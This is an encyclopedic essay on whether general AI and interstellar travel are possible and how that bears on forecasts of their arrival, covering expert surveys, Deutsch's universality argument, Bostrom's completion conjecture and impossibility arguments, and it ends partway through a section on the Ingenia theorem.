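# How beliefs about when a technology will arrive relate to beliefs about whether it is possible

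## Whether a technology can exist, whether it will be built, and when

People can disagree about whether a future technology could exist, whether anyone will ever build it, and when it will first appear. The answers are connected, since nobody will ever build an impossible machine, but people dispute how closely. Someone who says a technology is a century away may hold nearly the same belief as someone who says it will never exist, or quite a different one. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work.

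### A voyage to another star

A crewed voyage to another star is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, whatever the cost or the date. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on how astronomers might detect alien societies, argues that neither does. According to the paper, uncrewed probes can already make such a trip, given enough time, and a ship full of colonists would be much harder to engineer but meets no fundamental physical obstacle. The remaining barriers are a lack of will and technical work that is achievable but not yet done.

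Even if interstellar travel is possible, whether anyone will go depends on what people want and what they will pay for, not just on physics. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011) describes one reason to keep waiting, which is that a faster probe launched later will overtake any probe that leaves now. Millis does not think this deterrent will last for ever, because at some point waiting will no longer get a traveller there sooner. It also would not deter people who want to get away from Earth rather than arrive first.

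Millis also estimated when there would be enough energy to push a minimal ship of 500 people out of the solar system. He assumed that world energy production would keep growing at its 1980 to 2007 average of about 1.9% a year, and that humanity would give starflight the same share of its energy that the United States gave to launching the Space Shuttle in the peak year, a little over one part in a million. This gives a date of around 2200, or about 2100 if growth is one standard deviation faster and about 4200 if it is one standard deviation slower. He assumed perfect conversion of energy into motion for these dates; with an advanced rocket, the central date moves to about 2500.

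A reader can accept every step of that calculation and still think that no ship will ever leave, because the date is when the energy would be available, not when anyone would use it. Someone else may be sure that people will go one day but have no idea when. A third person may doubt that physics allows the voyage and still say that a launch, if it ever happens, will not happen before 2200. But if the laws of nature forbid the voyage, every launch date is wrong, so anyone who confidently predicts a launch in 2200 is also claiming that the voyage is possible. Knowing that a starship is possible, however, is not enough to predict whether or when one will be built.

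People often blur these questions in ordinary speech. Suppose an engineer, asked about starships, says "not for a hundred years". One listener may take this as a date, another as a prediction that no government or company will pay for a starship within any period worth planning for, and a third as a polite way of saying that starships are impossible. Even as a date, the answer is ambiguous. The engineer could mean that a launch within the century is out of the question, or only that a launch is more likely after that than before.

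### Kinds of possibility

The word "cannot" is just as ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of things that cannot happen, for different reasons. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because no one has yet built a plane that fast.

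Three kinds of possibility matter for technology:

- Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, the standard definition, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it. A ship that outruns light passes this test.
- Something is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature. The faster-than-light ship fails here and the slow colony ship passes.
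- Something is practically possible if people can do it with the knowledge, materials, money and time that they have or could get.

The same encyclopedia's *The Epistemology of Modality* makes a similar distinction within physical possibility, between what is possible in theory and what is technologically possible. Whether something is possible in principle depends only on logic and physics, while what is practically possible changes over time. For example, the claim about London and New York could become false next century without any change in the laws of nature.

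"Possible" also has a sense that philosophers call epistemic, which causes much of the confusion. Something is possible in this sense if it may be true for all the speaker knows. For example, a detective who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence rules him out. People who say that general AI "may be impossible" are usually talking about their evidence in the same way, not citing a law of physics. A machine either is physically possible or it is not, but a person can be 70% confident that it is, and a forecaster can use that probability.

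### Timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when a technology will first exist, given either as a single year or as the probability that it will exist by each of several years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early example for AI, a 2012–2013 survey of 170 people working in the field. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. The median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

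A forecaster's median year is the year at which their probability reaches 50%. Researchers also use "median" for the middle answer in a group of people, so the 2040 above is the median of the forecasters' median years. The average of the same answers was 2081, because a few very late dates raise the average but barely change the median.

A median year can also hide how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the technology will never arrive. A conditional timeline assumes that it will arrive, while an unconditional timeline allows for the possibility that it won't. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures for starflight. A ship leaves in sixty of them, and in thirty of those it leaves by 2200. The conditional median is then 2200, but the unconditional probability of a launch by 2200 is only 30%. The unconditional median is the later year by which a ship has left in fifty of the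 hundred futures. If more than half of the futures had no launch, there would be no unconditional median, however early the launches came in the rest. Two people who both say "2200" may therefore disagree widely if one means a conditional median and the other an unconditional one.

Researchers have used different methods to ask whether a technology will arrive as well as when. Müller and Bostrom let respondents who thought HLMI would not arrive tick "never" instead of giving a year. They also told all respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes one reason a technology might fail to appear. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts two separate questions. The first was how likely AGI was before 2100, and the second was in which year it would arrive, assuming it did come by then.

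Surveys also differ in whether they fix the dates or the probabilities. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used both of the usual forms in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Some respondents got a fixed-years question and estimated how likely it was that human-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The others got a fixed-probabilities question and estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

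Someone who thinks the technology is impossible can answer a fixed-years question with three zeros, but can't answer a fixed-probabilities question truthfully unless "never" is an option. However, a fixed-years answer of 20% within 50 years could come from someone who expects the technology in 80 years or from someone who thinks it will probably never exist.

### Why general AI is the main case

General AI has an unusually long record of predicted arrival dates. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split into three groups of roughly similar size, which expected machines to match human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, or later still. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level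 AI for the next three decades. By 2022, Zhang and colleagues could count nineteen surveys.

People also still dispute whether the technology is possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes experts as divided over both feasibility and timing. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and that a quarter of those who replied chose "never". So some experts in the field give dates while others say "never", often in answer to the same question.

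### How the date depends on the definition

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AGI had already arrived. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes their standard as the one people use to credit each other with general intelligence: enough breadth and depth across many domains, without perfection or superhuman skill.

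More such statements followed in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had already said so once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

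By contrast, the experts who answered Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100. They replied at least two months after the *Nature* comment, so newer systems can hardly explain why Chen and colleagues were so much more impressed. Much of the difference must come from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

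The late dates also call for some caution. The panel answered before Astra came out, and Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts over the previous eighteen months had been too slow. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought even superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Definitions can also change the forecast date within a single survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked random subsets of them about two milestones. One was HLMI, which they defined more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to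 do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although the milestones ought to arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Some respondents may have taken the question about occupations to be about when employers would replace people, although they were instructed to consider feasibility and not adoption. That mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it themselves when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment.

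A technology may not be widely used until long after it first exists. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capable system from its wide use and from its effects on society, and they note that American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

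How people define general AI affects whether they think it is possible, as well as when they expect it. Chen and colleagues think general AI already exists, so for them the question of whether it can exist is settled. Salvaggio objects that their case assumes functionalism, roughly the view that a machine which behaves intelligently is intelligent. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, complains that people have redefined AGI in terms of economic output or test scores, and argues that success on tests does not amount to general intelligence. Critics like these can agree with Chen and colleagues about everything a model does and still think that general AI has not been built, or even that it cannot be.

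### Four views of the relation

One view holds that possibility and timing are separate questions, so a person can be certain that general AI is possible and still expect it to be centuries away. Another holds that general AI cannot be built, so every predicted date for it is wrong. A third holds that anyone unsure whether general AI can exist should give some probability to "never" and correspondingly less to its arrival by any given year. A fourth holds that a distant date expresses doubt, and that people who say general AI is "a hundred years" away often mean, at least in part, that they do not believe in it.

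Some of these views can be combined. A person might think that forecasters should express doubt as a probability of "never", and also suspect that in practice they express it as a late date. But supporters of the different views disagree about whether experts keep the questions of possibility and timing separate when they answer both, and about how much the answers result from the way surveys are worded and analysed. They also disagree about what follows from a missing mechanism, a part of the technology that nobody yet knows how to make work, and about what to learn from earlier technologies that experts judged distant or impossible.

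## The view that possibility and timing are separate questions

On this view, whether a technology is possible and when it arrives depend on largely different things. The laws of nature determine what is possible, and they are the same now as in the Stone Age. The arrival date depends on when somebody finds out how to make the technology and whether anyone then pays for it.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has argued for this view at length in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in a 2012 essay on AGI for the magazine *Aeon*.

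### What physical law allows

Deutsch considers physical changes of every kind, from the formation of stars to the building of a radio telescope. *Travelling at the speed of light* (in/congruent, 2023) quotes a passage in which he argues that, with a given amount of time and resources, people with the right knowledge could bring about any such change unless the laws of nature forbid it. If no law forbade a change but no amount of knowledge could ever achieve it, its permanent absence would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, which in this case would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the change after all.

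A critic could question the premise that every regularity has an explanation, which Deutsch treats as a principle of science. Even with that premise, the argument shows only that the right knowledge would be enough, not that anyone will acquire it. Deutsch goes further in Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, where he says that only the laws of physics put insurmountable barriers in the way of creating knowledge. But people can still look in the wrong place, run out of money or lose interest.

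### Brains and computers

The quickest argument that general AI is possible is an existence proof. Human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so no law of nature can forbid a physical object from doing that. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) says Deutsch could have made his case simply by pointing this out.

However, the brain only shows that living tissue can be intelligent. Someone might accept that and still doubt that a digital computer could be. Deutsch's own argument addresses this doubt. He gives it in an abridged version of the essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries, and again in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. It has four steps:

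1. A universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can run any program that any other ordinary computer can run. A laptop is a close approximation to one, except that it has limited memory and will eventually break down.
2. In the 1980s Deutsch proved a similar result for quantum computers. He takes it to mean that a universal machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
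3. So, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as precisely as anyone likes.
4. A brain is a physical object. Some program therefore does everything that a brain does, and that program would be an AGI.

The argument assumes that brains obey the known laws of physics. Some people have suggested that brains exploit physics beyond quantum theory, but Deutsch considers this implausible as a source of human abilities. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, deny that a mind is a program.

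Universality also puts no limit on how much time and memory the program would need. But a brain uses only about a kilogram and a half of tissue and roughly 20 watts of power, so intelligence does not need astronomical resources. A computer that copied the brain's physics in detail might still use far more than the brain does.

### Why Deutsch gives no date

Deutsch's program exists only in the way a very long number exists before anyone has written it down. Nobody knows what the program is, and we can't tell from the argument how long it will take to find.

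In 2012, Deutsch thought that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, but he also thought it plausible that researchers needed only one more idea to succeed. These opinions are compatible, since someone could find the missing idea next week or not for centuries. He wrote that people who called AGI impossible and people who called it imminent were both "mistaken" in the full essay, which readers quote in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion.

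His reason for thinking the gap might be so small is less convincing. He argued that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for producing it must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. A reader in the LessWrong discussion replied that intelligence might need four ingredients, three of which chimpanzees already have. The genetic difference would then hold only the fourth, and engineers starting with none would have to find all four.

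Deutsch's position seems to have changed little since. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, saw no sign that it was imminent, and denied that progress in AI is progress in AGI. In the dialogue Walker hosted after ChatGPT came out, Deutsch still saw no sign of AGI but expected it to come one day. In July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

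According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks human thought is mainly a matter of choosing one's own motivations, which nobody can test for the way they would test software. But he accepted an example from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem, Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

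So Deutsch does have opinions about timing. He says that AGI shows no sign of being imminent, and by calling it inevitable he also predicts that somebody will build it. Neither opinion follows from the universality of computation. The first depends heavily on his idea of general intelligence, which is far more demanding than the standard by which Chen and colleagues judged that AGI had arrived.

### Predicting inventions

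Deutsch's reluctance to give dates comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. He still allowed some forecasts about society, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

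Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age discuss the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

Walker's *Against Bayesianism* gives Deutsch's example of a person in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy production. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy, so the forecast could not have included nuclear power. Even someone who had somehow known that nuclear power was coming would have gone wrong. They might have predicted that it would largely replace fossil fuels and so prevent global warming, because they could not have known that an environmental movement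 would later turn people against it.

These examples work because the forecaster has to describe the new idea to predict it. With the wheel, the description is most of the invention. But people can often say what a technology should do without knowing how to make it do so. Someone in 1850 could have predicted a cure for tuberculosis without knowing about antibiotics. Similarly, someone can predict that a machine will match people across nearly all cognitive work by 2060 without knowing how to build it. If general AI needs a new idea, the argument implies that no one can predict what that idea will be, but people may still be able to say something about when the machine will arrive.

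### A probability by a given year

Deutsch, as quoted on the personal site noah's notes, denies that any good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. As the site points out, people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power at all, so they did not even consider it unlikely.

Deutsch makes an exception for probabilities that come from a well-understood process. He told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but not the chance that an object from elsewhere in the galaxy will. He regards any statement that people will solve a problem "within X years" as a prophecy. Walker reminded him that his own book seemed to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put it that way, he had been wrong.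 He defended only the claims that no known law limits the human lifespan and that the processes known to kill people are physical faults that people could undo if they knew how.

This stems from his broader objection to treating scientific knowledge as a matter of probabilities. He relies on a result that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. To illustrate it, suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a coin has heads on both sides, and that otherwise it is fair. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is double-headed rises to one half. Popper and Miller split the double-headed theory into two statements. The first, "the toss lands heads or the coin is double-headed", follows from the evidence. The second, "the toss lands tails or the coin is double-headed", goes beyond it, and its probability falls from two thirds to one half. They concluded that evidence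 never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence.

But a person who has to bet on the coin cares about the theory as a whole, and the theory has become more probable. A Physics Today review of Deutsch's book calls it "deeply problematic" to deny that evidence can make a scientific law more probable, if that is what Deutsch means.

Forecasters of general AI also don't need a theory of how minds work, because they can base a degree of belief on weaker evidence, such as how quickly AI systems are improving and how long researchers took to solve comparable problems. They can set aside some probability for methods nobody has thought of. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended giving an explicit probability to "other hypotheses".

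Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that predictability is a matter of degree. People have some ability to predict the future if they can rule out even one scenario, or if they can show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another. He adds that distant events are not always harder to predict than near ones. For example, it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five.

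Deutsch could reply that any such numbers will be unreliable, and past forecasts give him some support. *The Beginning of Infinity* argues that people who try to predict new knowledge tend to be too pessimistic, because they imagine the future using only what they know today. Its example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894, not long before relativity and quantum theory, that the chance of new discoveries overturning the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Todd's finding that most recent AI forecasts were too slow fits this pattern.

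But many older AI forecasts erred in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. Alan Turing expected in 1950 that by 2000 people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Bostrom also notes that the predicted date of the "singularity", an abrupt transformation of the world by machine intelligence, had moved back by about a year every year. I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000; Vernor Vinge, in 1993, expected it before 2023; and Ray Kurzweil, in 2005, expected it by 2045. Since people have made large errors in both directions, a forecaster has good reason to spread the probability over a wide range of years. But this still produces a probability for each year, which Deutsch says nobody can have.

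### The technological completion conjecture

A forecaster needs a further principle to get from "this is possible" to "somebody will build it". Bostrom proposes one, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the whole box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

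The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can hold even if a particular machine is never built, as long as people find another way to do the same job. It also does not imply that people will use every capability they obtain. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a stronger version, in which people eventually obtain every capability that physics allows. This version is harder to believe because there may be many trivial capabilities that nobody bothers to develop.

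Bostrom describes two ways his version of the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible but so difficult that even endless research would never reach it, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before every possible capability has been developed.

Someone who accepts the conjecture can use it to estimate the probability that people will never build general AI. Suppose they are 95% confident that general AI is possible, and 80% confident that, if it is, research will continue for as long as it takes. They should then be at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% confident that people will build it one day, and at most 24% confident that people never will. Any doubt about the conjecture itself lowers the 76%.

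This calculation includes no date, and the conjecture would be equally true if general AI arrived in 2030 or in the year 30,000. It connects whether a technology is possible with whether anyone will ever build it, but connects neither with when it might be built. A person can therefore accept the conjecture and still hold that possibility and timing are separate questions.

### Possible technologies that nobody built

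Nuclear-pulse spacecraft are an awkward case for the conjecture. From 1958 to 1965, a US team that included the physicist Freeman Dyson worked on Project Orion, a design for a ship that would eject atomic bombs behind it and use a huge plate with shock absorbers to catch the force of the blasts. In 1959 the team flew a small model with chemical explosives. Nobody tested the full design, so it might have failed for reasons the engineers did not foresee, but no known law of physics rules it out. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The project lost its funding soon afterwards, and no one has built such a ship.

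This does not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture sets no deadline. No unbuilt technology could refute it while research continues, which makes it hard to test. Bostrom's supporters can also say that the important capability is carrying heavy loads quickly through space, which a different engine may one day provide. But Orion shows that a project can stop for political and financial reasons after its engineers have flown a model. Anyone who had predicted a launch date from the state of the engineering alone would have been wrong.

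Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine fits the conjecture better. Babbage began designing this general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s and never completed it. His designs were realistic. In 1991 the Science Museum in London built the calculating section of another of his unbuilt machines, Difference Engine No. 2, from his drawings of the 1840s, and it worked. But people got general-purpose computing another way, from the electronic machines of the 1940s. Someone who judged in 1850 that such a computer was possible would have been right, but could hardly have worked out from Babbage's plans when one would arrive.

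General AI might also remain unbuilt because nobody wants it. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that people need a single system that does everything, since specialised tools are more efficient. Nobody asks, he said, for one machine that can both fly passengers across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. Deutsch replied that half a century ago a washing machine like his would have run on custom circuits that could do nothing else, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one of those. He suspects that people will want general intelligence for similar reasons. Work on general AI also seems less likely than Orion to stop for lack of money, because AI companies can sell systems that fall well short of general AI, whereas Orion's designers had nothing to sell until the ship flew.

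### Whether possibility in principle is too cheap a claim

Physics allows many things that nobody expects to see, so knowing that it allows general AI may seem useless. Pinker made a similar point to Deutsch. In theory, he said, a universal Turing machine could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, but this assumes unlimited time and computing power, and no engineering company is going to reach AGI that way. Deutsch agreed, and added that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge. A government deciding whether to regulate AI learns little from hearing that the right program exists among all possible programs.

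People who hold that the two questions are separate can accept most of what Pinker says, because his objection applies to deriving a date from possibility alone, which they agree cannot be done. They can also reply that knowing a goal is possible helps in deciding whether to pursue it. A long history of failure does not show that a possible goal is hopeless, so it makes sense to look for the missing knowledge, whereas the search would waste money if physics forbade the goal, as it forbids perpetual motion machines. The claim that general AI is possible is also not trivial, since some experts reject it.

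Researchers can sometimes make a claim of possibility more informative. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulations to work out how a system would behave before anyone can build it. Millis's calculation of the energy a starship would need is similar. Researchers can use such work to estimate what a machine could do and how much energy or material it would need, and to examine possible ways to build it.

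The method does not always settle whether something is feasible. Drexler and others applied it at length to molecular nanotechnology, which would build products with molecular-scale machinery, but Bostrom reported in 2009 that there was still no consensus on whether this could work. Even a sound, detailed design may be little help in predicting when a technology will arrive. Babbage's drawings for Difference Engine No. 2 were good enough to build from, but more than 140 years passed before anyone built the machine.

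## The view that general AI cannot be built

People who think that nobody can ever build general AI consider a forecast that it will arrive in the year 3000 just as wrong as a forecast of 2030.

In 2020 Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) announced a book whose authors disagree: "not by 2025, not ever". By most definitions, general AI had not been built by the end of 2025. But this is little evidence that it never will be, because someone who expected it in 2035 would also have predicted that it would not arrive by 2025.

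### How much the claim rules out

People who call general AI impossible may mean quite different things. From strongest to weakest, they may mean that:

- no machine of any kind can have general intelligence;
- no digital computer can have it, although some other device might;
- a computer could have it in principle, but finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time;
- present methods cannot produce it, although others might.

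The best-known argument that digital computers cannot match the human mind comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, traces it to Kurt Gödel's proof that no sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can prove its own consistency. Yet people can often see that such a system is consistent, so they seem to know something the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the human mind goes beyond any computer program. But this follows only if people can see that the particular system matching their own reasoning is consistent. That system would be enormously complicated, and it might not be consistent.

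Even if the argument works, it leaves room for machines other than Turing machines. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes Penrose's suggestion that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can perform. An engineer who discovered how brains perform it might build a device that does the same, and people could then disagree about when such a device will arrive.

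Someone who believes only that present methods will fail could expect general AI in five years or in five hundred. In a 2022 paper, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave, which language models lack, but he also proposed a different design. Many AI researchers said in a 2025 AAAI survey that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to be enough. A reader could agree with LeCun or with these researchers and still expect general AI at any date.

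Arguments for impossibility are often weaker than they sound. Guerzhoy sorted prominent arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke, and found that a surprising number are about learning. According to these arguments, a program could do the job, but no language model could learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. He also distinguishes people who assert a limit, which requires proof, from people who only conjecture that there may be one.

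### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of the book that Buffalo announced, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue for the strongest claim on the list. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at Buffalo. They are materialists and agree that matter can think, as it does in brains, but they deny that engineers can make a machine that thinks.

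They argue that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, so no computer, however fast, can reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. Engineers can model what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, such as a nuclear reactor in normal operation. But a human being is a complex system, which in their sense keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can describe such systems only in part. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a computer's best imitation of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of what the weather does.

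In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the argument a formal core based on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time, in a single history, equals its average across all the histories it could have had. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across all possible players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. Over a long game, a typical player's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949), and almost everyone loses nearly everything.

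This matters for machine learning because a learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n past examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A low average error on past examples reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and nobody can collect an adequate sample of it.

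However, Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a gamble is non-ergodic, and a few lines of code can simulate it exactly because the odds and multipliers never change. They say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but in that case non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling. Their important claim is that human behaviour changes in ways that no learner could follow. Their formal argument does not establish this, because it shows only that good past performance does not guarantee good future performance, not that future performance will be bad. People also learn from the past and face new situations without such a guarantee.

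Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to a new situation with no preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But if the brain can do this, a physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. Engineers might then be able to build another such system without a complete model of the mind. They already train language models without an adequate theory of how language works, though Landgrebe and Smith consider the results only partial models.

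Deutsch's argument from universal computation is a more direct challenge, and Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to it. First, they say that the principle behind it is a conjecture about physics, and that physicists' models of nature are too incomplete to support it. Second, they say that a computer can simulate a physical system only if someone supplies the equations and the starting state. For a brain, they say, this means the quantum state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Third, they say that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the courses a brain might take, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

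The point about the starting state is sound, but it only rules out copying a particular brain particle by particle. Deutsch concluded that a suitable program exists, and researchers may be able to find one without measuring anyone's brain. The answer about prediction is irrelevant, because general AI does not have to foresee the future. It would be enough for a simulated brain to follow one plausible course, since it would then behave like a person.

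Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that general AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and do not prove that no other kind of theory could exist. He also thinks a machine may not need a perfect model of the mind. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never asked for a perfect model, and that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on the first attempt. They also thought this limit was permanent, because human mathematical ability probably has a biological basis and extends only to regular patterns.

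Smith used to sound less certain. In 2022, University at Buffalo quoted him as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That is compatible with a very late date, since someone might make such a revolution one day. But by 2026, Landgrebe and Smith had said they did not think the human mind could create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of machine learning. This is an opinion about future discoveries, and if Popper was right that nobody can predict what people will come to know, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that people will never find this mathematics.

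### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a weaker claim and offer a mathematical proof of it. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person is possible in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and argue that finding such a program from data is intractable.

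A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, so many that a faster computer hardly helps.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies this condition:

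Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that suit situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If B contains 1,000 behaviours and B_s contains 10, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), and her chance of finding such a program only has to be non-negligible. Both the margin and the chance may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n.

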